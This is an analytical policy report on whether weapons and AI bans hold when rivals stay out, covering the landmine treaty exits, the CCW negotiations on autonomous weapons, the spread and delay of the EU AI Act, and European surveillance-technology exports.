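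A ban on a civilian use such as live facial recognition would not need a treaty to spread. Other governments could copy it, as they did with the first aerosol bans, if policing did not get worse.

The biological weapons treaty is the most important warning for military uses of AI. The Soviet Union hid dozens of biological weapons laboratories and factories, and target-selection software would be much easier to hide. The United States lost little by this deception because it had decided to give up biological weapons before the treaty existed. A country that gives up a military use of AI mainly to get a treaty takes a larger risk than one that would be content without that use even if the treaty failed.

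## Does a ban last when the rival does not join it?

Russia never joined the landmine treaty, but five countries that border it did. They kept the ban on anti-personnel mines for 13 to 22 years, and then all five left within two months of each other. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Joined | Left | Reason its government gave |
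|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Freedom to choose weapons for NATO's eastern flank |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | The same, and "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | Freedom to choose weapons for NATO's eastern flank |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | Defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Freedom to choose weapons, in a "race for security" |

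### Leaving before a war

In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wanted to show Russia that they would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. In April, Finland's prime minister announced that Finland intended to leave too. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says leaving allows the country to start planning for mines again.

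The treaty's exit clause helps to explain the timing, because it gave worried members a reason to leave before a war began. A member can leave six months after it notifies the UN, but if it is at war when the six months end, it has to stay until the war is over. This rule already kept Ukraine from leaving. Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since 2022 in violation of the treaty, and in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" its membership. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and the other members rejected the move that December. ICDS, a defence think tank in Estonia, concludes that the other five left while they still lawfully could.

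Three of the five countries plan to make mines again. Finland destroyed its stockpile of a million mines in 2015 and is now preparing to produce a million more, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026). Officials told Reuters that Finland and Lithuania would supply Ukraine as well as themselves, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. Poland, which destroyed more than a million mines by 2016, plans to lay new ones along its eastern border and may export some to Ukraine, according to a Reuters report cited by Common Dreams. The Baltic states say they would lay anti-personnel mines only after fighting started.

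Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, which no country had done before.

### Are the mines worth it?

The military case for mines rests mostly on the war in Ukraine. Before the Ukrainian offensive of 2023, Russian forces built more than 800 kilometres of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. ICDS says this line played a significant part in stopping the offensive. Mines slow attackers down and steer them towards places where artillery and drones can hit them. But ICDS is discussing all landmines, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has always allowed. Estonia could have built much of such a line without leaving the treaty. Anti-personnel mines would add to it, mainly by making it dangerous for soldiers to clear the other mines on foot, but the Russian line doesn't show how much.

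The campaigners Wareham and Lodenius argue in *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* that the withdrawals are more a signal of resolve than a new defence, and could harm the countries' own citizens more than an enemy. They note that 85% of recorded casualties worldwide in 2023 were civilians. That figure probably overstates the danger of a marked and fenced minefield in Finland, because many of the casualties occur in places such as Myanmar and Syria, where fighters often leave mines unmarked. But Wareham and Lodenius found no public discussion in the five countries of how the armed forces would mark and fence mined areas.

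Both sides can point to Ukraine, where mines helped stop an army but may now, along with unexploded shells, contaminate almost a quarter of the country, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Mark Hiznay, an editor of the campaign's yearly report, Landmine Monitor (2025), warns that clearing such land can take decades. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) fears that the plan will reverse decades of humanitarian progress. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. The five exits can hardly have contributed, since the first took effect four days before the end of that year.

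Finland also had a substitute for mines. The Finnish company Insta makes an explosive charge that a drone can drop or a soldier can place on the ground, and it goes off only when an operator presses a button. The treaty allows this, but unlike a mine, the charge needs someone to watch the ground, which is a problem for a country with a long border and few soldiers. An army choosing between piloted and autonomous drones faces much the same problem.

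### What kept them in for so long?

Russia was outside the treaty throughout and had the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines, so its absence alone cannot explain why the five countries left when they did. They had changed their view of how likely a Russian attack was and what it would look like. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. It also lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy.

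Alliance protection could explain the earlier restraint of the Baltic states, which joined the treaty at about the time they joined NATO, in 2004, and of Poland, which had been a NATO member since 1999. It doesn't explain Finland's. Finland gave up mines in 2012, when it had a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and no military alliance, and decided to bring them back two years after joining NATO. Finnish planners' expectations of Russia seem to have mattered more than whether they had allies. Allies also help only if they come in time, and mines are meant to hold an attacker until they do.

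Norway has stayed in the treaty, although it is in NATO and borders Russia. The border is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, a long way from Norway's main cities. Norway had also hosted part of the treaty negotiations, so leaving would have been more embarrassing for it than for Finland.

Most of the 162 remaining members don't expect an invasion. They would gain little from mines, which would mostly endanger their own farmers, so giving them up is the better choice whatever Russia does. The treaty has brought these countries large benefits without Russia. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

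Those members could do little to stop the others from leaving. African countries, led by South Africa, asked the five to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, signed an appeal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). At their December meeting the members expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The treaty has no penalty for leaving, though a penalty might have discouraged countries from joining.

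### How one country can block 127 others

Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons have so far tried to include their rivals from the start. Since 2013 they have discussed the subject in the CCW, the UN weapons convention, whose 128 members include the United States, Russia and China. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Fewer countries want the result to be legally binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

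The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven of them wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the committees proposed 30 days spread over two years. The United States suggested five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

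The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. Russia used this power on the first day to hold up the agenda. If a two-thirds majority were enough, 86 members could adopt a text, and Russia would need 42 others to help it block one.

A veto also weakens a text long before anyone votes on it, because supporters give up points in the hope of avoiding an objection. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened in Geneva. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the draft referred to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions".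 Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The members finally agreed to spend two years drafting "an instrument" by consensus, without settling whether it will be binding. Any member can therefore block the text in 2028, or agree to it only if it is voluntary. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the talks should establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones governments could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That would be useful if the members could agree on it. The United States and Russia are still taking part.

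A CCW protocol binds only the countries that choose to join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. Instead, it blocked the protocol. One likely reason is that other governments and the press would have judged Russian weapons by a UN protocol even if Russia had not joined it.

### A treaty among the willing

Supporters of a ban could negotiate it in another forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Some observers and former military officials already recommend this, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. A group of governments could hold its own conference and invite others, or the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, could open negotiations.

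Even a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could influence them, because outsiders sometimes follow a rule they have not signed. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet for two decades it made no anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint ended during the war in Ukraine. President Biden sent Ukraine banned mines in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use by American forces.

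A treaty on autonomous weapons would also change less at first than the landmine treaty did. Landmine treaty members had stockpiles to destroy and fields to clear, but few of the governments calling for a ban on autonomous weapons have any. The main early effect would be to stop members from buying them. That could still be worthwhile, because some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR. If a hundred governments refused to buy them, manufacturers would lose customers and armed groups would have fewer weapons to steal.

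The treaty would be weakest where the weapons are most likely to be used. Ukraine would not join during the war, and Finland or Poland would probably stay out or leave again in a crisis. The CCW includes the countries with the weapons, but it can adopt only what all of them accept. Supporters can use both, since they can keep talking in Geneva after making a treaty elsewhere.

### Does giving something up require the rival's agreement?

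A country can start a ban without its rival joining. Estonia, Finland and Poland all gave up anti-personnel mines while Russia kept millions, and nobody attacked them for at least the next 13 years.

A country can also keep a ban without a signed agreement, but it must believe it could defend itself without the weapon if the rival attacked. Estonia might have left the landmine treaty even if Russia had been a member, because Estonia fears Russian soldiers and tanks more than Russian mines. It would probably want mines even against an army that had none. Ukraine's complaint is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Its foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage", which a ban that both sides obeyed would have removed.

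Autonomous weapons combine both problems. Their resistance to jamming is useful whatever weapons the enemy has, but the value of their speed depends on how fast the enemy's weapons are. A front-line country that gave them up alone would therefore probably go back to them at least as readily as Finland went back to mines, and faster.

A ban that lasts only until a crisis can still be worth having. For more than a decade Finland had no stockpile that could leak, explode or fall into the wrong hands, and it spent money on alternatives that it can still use. But other governments should not treat a promise from a threatened country as permanent, and those drafting a new treaty have to decide how difficult leaving should be. Frightened members will leave before a war if the treaty stops them from leaving during one, but if it lets them leave then, the ban may disappear when it matters most.

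### Options short of a global treaty

A country can declare that it will not use a weapon unless its rival does. Many governments that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but never used them against each other on the battlefield. A country that makes this kind of promise does not fully give up the weapon, because it has to keep it ready.

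The payoffs used earlier for the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma show what such a declaration can achieve. Suppose a rival secretly keeps the weapon, and the country needs one month out of ten to find out and restore its own. The country scores 0 for one month and 2 for the other nine, an average of 1.8 instead of 0. In the assurance game, the country needs to be only 17% sure that its rival will hold back, compared with 67% before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheating rival scores 4 for one month and 2 for nine, an average of 2.2, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If the country takes more than five months to find out and restore its weapon, the rival again does better by cheating.

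The main weakness of a conditional promise not to use autonomous weapons is that a rival's use of them would be discovered slowly, because autonomous attacks are hard to confirm. A mistaken report could also end restraint on both sides. Governments could reduce this risk by naming the evidence that would release them from the promise, such as a finding by an independent panel.

Allies can also agree on limits among themselves. NATO members do not expect to fight each other, so none would lose an advantage over another by promising not to field weapons that select people as targets. A common rule would make it easier to fight together. FOI expects trouble between Finland and Sweden over mines, because the two armies cooperate closely and Sweden interprets the landmine treaty strictly. But an agreement among allies does not restrain Russia, and the United States, the ally that matters most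 to Estonia's defence, is unlikely to accept one. Allies can also leave a treaty together, as the Baltic states did with the landmine treaty, which makes leaving less embarrassing for each.

A third possibility is to ban the use of a weapon but allow research into defending against it. The landmine treaty has a small exception like this, which lets members keep a few mines to train the people who clear them. Members report how many they keep, and a growing number would look suspicious. Nobody can count copies of software this way, so a country could hide a weapons programme behind defensive research, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. The exception would be safer if it covered only systems that shoot down drones and missiles, and if other members could attend the tests. Observers can see whether a test interceptor is firing at a drone or at a human-shaped dummy, even if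 they never see its code.

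## Do European AI rules spread to other countries or drive AI out of Europe?

The European Union restricted civilian uses of AI without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company in the world that sells AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce results that people use there. Some European politicians hoped that companies would follow the rules everywhere and that other governments would copy them. Critics expected companies to keep their products and investment out of Europe. Both have happened, but less than either side predicted.

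### What the Act bans and what it regulates

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned eight practices, four of which involve reading people's faces and bodies. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime, and they normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. Nobody may build a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to infer a person's race, politics or sexual orientation. The other four bans cover social scoring, predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime, harmful manipulation, and exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty. The maximum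 fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also has a legal category of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applications. Companies may sell these systems, but they must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, let people oversee the system and report serious incidents, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The category excludes weapons because the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has therefore given up some surveillance uses, with exceptions, and regulated many other civilian ones, but left its members free to field autonomous weapons. It also left them free to export banned systems, since the Act does not address sales to customers outside the EU.

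### Why companies might follow European rules everywhere

The idea that EU rules spread without treaties or other governments' cooperation comes from *The Brussels Effect* (2012) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She argued that companies that want European customers adopt the rules and then often find it simplest to apply them everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes because their own companies already comply with it and want their competitors to do the same.

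Bradford set five conditions for a market's rules to spread to other countries. The market must be large, and its regulator must have the expertise and institutions to regulate well and must want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave. Consumers rarely move to escape a regulation, but capital can, which is why *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) contrasts Europe's consumer rules with American rules for banks. Finally, companies must find it costly or awkward to make different versions of a product for different regions.

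The last condition depends on the product. Suppose a company sells hiring software in the United States and has already adapted it to EU rules. Selling the European version to Americans too would cost €2 million in extra checks and €1 million in lost sales, so the company would do it only if maintaining a separate American version cost more than €3 million. Retraining the software on different data might cost that much, but switching off an on-screen notice for American users costs almost nothing.

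Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the conditions to the first draft of the Act. They estimated that the EU had at least 15% of the world's AI market, served mostly by multinational companies, and rated its capacity to regulate as high. They did not expect the United States to adopt stricter rules. They thought China might in some areas, but was unlikely to restrict its own government's use of AI. They expected companies to spread the duties for "high-risk" systems in medical devices, probably in software that manages workers, and possibly in biometric identification. They thought this was less likely in credit scoring and government services, because local suppliers often serve those markets.

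They thought the bans would hardly spread through companies. A company that withdraws a banned product has no European version to sell abroad, so it never faces the choice in the hiring example. At most, a ban might make the product less respectable elsewhere. Even if all the "high-risk" duties had spread, they would have covered a limited part of the industry, since Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that such systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

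### Did the conditions hold?

Regulatory capacity has been weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung assumed. An association of testing companies told Euronews that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The technical standards for complying with the Act were also late, and a company cannot apply European rules worldwide before it knows what they require.

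The size of the European market may also matter less in AI than it did in earlier digital services. Mok (2025) points out in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that many governments now want their own language models, trained on their own languages and data. They are less likely to wait for rules the EU wrote for American companies. He also notes that the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls, while Europe relies on others wanting to sell there.

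### Which companies changed what they do?

The main evidence that companies outside Europe follow the Act comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that only 13% of these companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those mention the Act. Of the companies that mention it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3% of the total, and about 34 of them are American.

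Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but being based outside the EU doesn't exempt them if people there use their systems. Most of the American companies citing the Act are in information technology, and many probably have European customers. The figures also cannot show whether a company sells the European version of its product to American buyers, as the Brussels effect requires. According to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a *Brussels Times* opinion piece otherwise hopeful about the Act, some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

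There is better evidence for the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Princeton student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR rights to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Some of those websites may have been preparing for California's privacy law, which gives similar rights and took effect in January 2020.

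The rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, are more promising. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted at least part of a voluntary EU code that explains how to comply, while Meta refused to sign. The code asks developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious dangers. When a developer trains one model for the whole world, these tests would cover users outside Europe too. But the leading American laboratories were already running such tests before the code existed, so Europe is only partly responsible for them.

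### Which governments copied the Act?

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, borrows the structure of the EU's AI Act but is much weaker. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses, and its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a thousandth of the EU's largest.

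Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk and lists prohibited acts. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that covers both banned and high-risk uses, and sent it to the lower house. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, named Peru as the clearest imitator of the EU's law and otherwise found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar ones. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed a law without penalties that year, and the US state of Colorado postponed its own law on high-risk AI.

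The evidence that any of these governments acted because of Europe is mostly that their rules resemble Europe's. Sorting systems by risk is a fairly obvious approach, and South Korea and Vietnam both wanted to promote their own AI industries as well as regulate them. Europe did at least supply the vocabulary. A country can also copy a law it cannot enforce, as analysts told CEPA about Peru. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) records a wider criticism that European rules may suit neither the economies nor the enforcement capacity of developing countries.

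The European ban on live facial recognition has not spread even to Britain, a close neighbour. British police work closely with EU forces and the British public has similar concerns about privacy, but in November 2026 the government chose to regulate the cameras and buy more of them.

### What have Europeans gone without?

Some companies have kept AI models out of Europe. According to FII Institute (2026), the largest provider of open models, clearly Meta, held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025 because of regulatory risk. Meta's licences for Llama 4 and for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Tencent, a Chinese company, excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for its Hunyuan models.

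Meta's licences barred Europeans from building with the models but let them use finished products that contained them. A programmer in Lyon, for example, could use a Llama 4 app built in Boston but could not build one. The restriction therefore moved development out of Europe and did much less to protect Europeans from any risks the model carried.

The AI Act was not the only cause, and probably not the main one. In 2024 Meta's main complaint was that it was unclear whether the GDPR let it train models on Europeans' posts. Tencent also excluded Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, and this suggests a broader wariness of regulators. FII Institute cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches and a third reported removing features to comply with regulation. Because the survey includes Britain, it doesn't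 isolate the Act's effects, and companies that dislike a regulation have a reason to exaggerate its effects.

Investment figures are even weaker evidence of the Act's effects. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, puts 2024 investment at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States. That year American companies produced 40 large models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. None of the Act's bans or duties applied until February 2025. Investors may have anticipated them, but Europe trailed the United States in software and venture capital long before anyone proposed the Act. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, warns that compliance costs and fines could deter American investment, but this is a forecast. The most expensive duties have not started, so there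 is little to measure yet.

### How much leaked in other fields?

Economists have had much longer to look for leakage from the EU's carbon price, which has applied to power stations and large factories since 2005. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) studied multinationals, where leakage should be easiest to find because a company with plants on several continents can move production without building anything. They used the emissions that 1,122 such companies reported for each region between 2007 and 2014. The carbon price covered 261 of them. If it had driven production abroad, those 261 companies' emissions should have shifted from Europe to other regions more than the other companies' emissions did.

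The researchers found no such shift, even towards countries with lax climate policies or among companies that use a lot of energy. But carbon was cheap for much of the period, at around €5 a tonne in 2013, and many factories received free permits. The result shows that a modest cost did not cause measurable leakage, but not what a high cost would do.

Data protection law imposed larger changes on companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. The European companies stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than they would have if they had kept pace with the Americans. The law was intended to cause some of that reduction. The comparison doesn't show whether American companies took over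 any of the lost activity, so 26% is not a measure of leakage, but it does show that a strict digital law can substantially reduce what companies do in Europe.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found the opposite of leakage. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and counted how often each site contacted outside companies, such as advertisers, when somebody opened a page. Websites cut back on these contacts, including websites that the law did not bind. However, Google lost less business than its smaller competitors and gained market share, so a rule that spreads abroad can still strengthen the largest foreign company.

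In one respect, the AI Act should drive less business out of Europe than the EU's carbon price did. For most of its history, the carbon price applied to European factories but not to imports, so a company could avoid it by making steel in Turkey and selling it in Germany. The EU began charging importers of some goods only in 2026. The AI Act, like the GDPR, applies to products supplied to European users, so a company that moves from Paris to New York must still comply when it sells to Europeans. It can avoid the rules only by keeping its products out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models.

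### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended its AI Act for fear of losing AI companies, before anyone had shown that they were leaving. The European Commission proposed the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of the duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start.

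According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless they are substantially changed, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A city that buys software in 2027 to decide on welfare claims could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties applied.

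The amendments also added two bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both also apply to general image generators if such images or material are foreseeable and the company has not taken reasonable precautions.

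The Commission blamed the delay on member states' slow preparations and companies' need for more time, and both problems were real. But the Commission also presented the wider package as a way to make Europe more competitive, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause in the "high-risk" rules. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who feared being left behind if the United States kept its rules light. Mok reports similar complaints from France and Germany on behalf of their start-ups.

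American officials were pressing for changes at the same time. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked tariff relief to reform of the EU's digital rules, and that Reuters attributed the proposed delay to complaints from large technology companies. However, Washington's main targets were two other laws, one on competition in digital markets and one on online content, and CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* notes that the Omnibus changed neither. If American pressure had been decisive, the Commission would probably have weakened those laws first. European governments' own worries, together with the missing standards, explain the delay at least as well.

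The European consumer organisation BEUC called the Commission's proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", while an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google wanted bolder changes. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the final changes are cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. That is a fair description of the duties, which are mostly intact. But a second delay would now be easier to justify, and foreign governments deciding whether to copy the Act have seen the EU hesitate.

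### Which AI rules travel?

Companies are most likely to apply European rules worldwide when the rules affect how they build a product they sell everywhere. Requirements to test a general-purpose model, secure it and keep records of its training are examples, because the developer does the work once. Labels, filters and on-screen notices are easier to confine to Europe. The new ban on intimate images may or may not spread this way. A company could switch off its filter outside Europe, but it would then have to justify leaving American women unprotected.

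Bans on government uses of AI spread only if other governments choose to copy them, and few have so far. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of billions of faces from photographs on the internet. European data protection authorities fined it tens of millions of euros before the AI Act banned the practice, yet American police forces still use its service.

The bans nevertheless held up better under pressure than the rest of the Act. The Omnibus postponed duties that cost many companies money, but it kept all eight original bans and added two. Few large European companies earned anything from social scoring or from reading pupils' emotions, so hardly anyone had a commercial reason to fight those bans. The survival of the ban on live facial recognition is harder to explain, because police forces want the technology, but its exceptions leave them some room to use it.

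## Do countries that restrict surveillance AI at home still sell it abroad?

Most of them do. The EU's AI Act bans several kinds of surveillance inside the EU, but European companies can still sell the same systems to foreign governments. Some American cities have barred their police from using facial recognition, while American companies sell surveillance AI in dozens of countries. China, the largest exporter, has limited how its businesses may use facial recognition but has put few limits on police use.

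Most of the AI Act's bans apply only to selling or using a system in the EU, so a French company could build software that scores citizens' behaviour and sell it to a ministry outside the EU. EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, a statement by a coalition of rights groups, criticised this gap after the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, written during the negotiations, called it a "flagrant double-standard".

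### Three European companies in China

In September 2020, Amnesty International's *EU companies selling surveillance tools to China's human rights abusers* described sales by three companies to Chinese police forces and police-linked institutions. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *EU must tighten rules on surveillance tech exports, rights groups say* (2020) included the companies' replies.

| Company | What Amnesty found | What the company replied |
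|---|---|---|
| Morpho (France), now part of Idemia | It won a 2015 contract to supply facial recognition equipment to Shanghai's police | The system was an old one that identified faces in recorded footage, not live, and Idemia does not sell facial recognition to China |
| Axis (Sweden) | Its cameras helped the city of Guilin expand a police network from 8,000 to 30,000 cameras | Customers around the world use its cameras for safety, and it screens its buyers |
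| Noldus (Netherlands) | It sold software that reads emotions from faces to China's Ministry of Public Security and to universities with police links | Nobody could use the software for mass surveillance, and it knew of no abuse |

Idemia's reply is hard to follow, because a system that identifies faces in footage is facial recognition. Noldus was probably right that software for reading expressions can't pick a wanted person out of a crowd, but the software carries risks other than mass surveillance, and the EU has since banned reading people's emotions at school and at work. Amnesty showed who bought the products and what those buyers were known for, which is weaker evidence than linking a product to an arrest.

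Axis also told Amnesty that its cameras needed no export licence. This was true at the time and remained true after the EU's later reform.

### What the export rules cover

EU companies need a licence from their national government to export items on the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list includes equipment for intercepting phone calls, tools for controlling spyware and devices that break into locked phones. In 2021 the EU added a "catch-all" rule for surveillance products that are not on the list. An exporter that knows a buyer intends to use such a product for repression or serious human rights violations must tell its government, which can then require a licence. The government can also require one without such a notice.

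The catch-all rule covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance that uses data from computer or telecommunications systems. The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) exclude cameras that film people in public places, however sharp their pictures. The guidelines don't automatically include facial recognition software, since people also use it to unlock phones and pass through passport gates. Software that analyses stored video might be covered if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance.

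SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, pointed out that facial recognition is hard to classify as covert under this test, because police usually run it on footage from cameras that everyone can see. The guidelines leave a small opening by treating filming in public as potentially covert if the authorities use the footage for purposes that people were not told about. A government could argue that a camera put up to watch traffic becomes covert when software starts picking out protesters. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies, asked for narrower text stating explicitly that the rule does not cover software that only detects a face without identifying it.

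The controls are also limited by what the exporter knows. The guidelines require "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, not just a theoretical risk. Exporters are also expected to investigate, and the guidelines list warning signs, such as a buyer with close ties to a repressive government. But a company that finds such a sign may lose the sale, so it has little reason to look hard. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) quotes a leaflet in which the German export authority warns that wilfully looking away may count as knowledge. That reading of the rule is sensible, but it applies only to exporters that deal with the German authority.

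### How often do governments refuse?

EU governments approved 293 exports of surveillance products in 2024 and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The refusal rate was about 4%, down from about 6% in 2023. Companies may apply only when they expect approval, so the low rate doesn't prove that governments are lax. Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 applications were for equipment that intercepts telecommunications, so the figures are weak evidence about facial recognition, most of which is probably exported without a licence application.

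Individual licensing decisions are more worrying. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for their licensing data, and seven supplied it. Bulgaria had licensed spyware, interception equipment or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, although researchers had already documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists. Poland licensed interception equipment for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry said that several agencies had assessed the sale and found no risk of human rights violations, yet Rwanda had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) says that other EU governments also seem to issue such licences often. Most of these products are not AI, but the same officials would apply the same rules to AI systems.

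The public can rarely check such decisions because the Commission's yearly report lists technologies and destinations separately. It shows that somebody applied to export interception equipment and that somebody applied to export to Rwanda, but not whether this was the same application. The Commission says that combining the two could expose companies' business secrets and undercut governments that refuse licences.

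The EU's export rules may change. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation in June 2026, and PwC's *EU Commission* (2026) says the public could comment until mid-October.

### China and the United States

China's rules on facial recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Businesses must have a specific purpose for scanning faces and offer people who refuse another way to prove their identity. The rules ban the equipment in places such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. In other public places, anyone installing it must need it for public security and put up a sign. Police surveillance meets that condition almost by definition, so China still allows at home the kind of surveillance technology it sells abroad.

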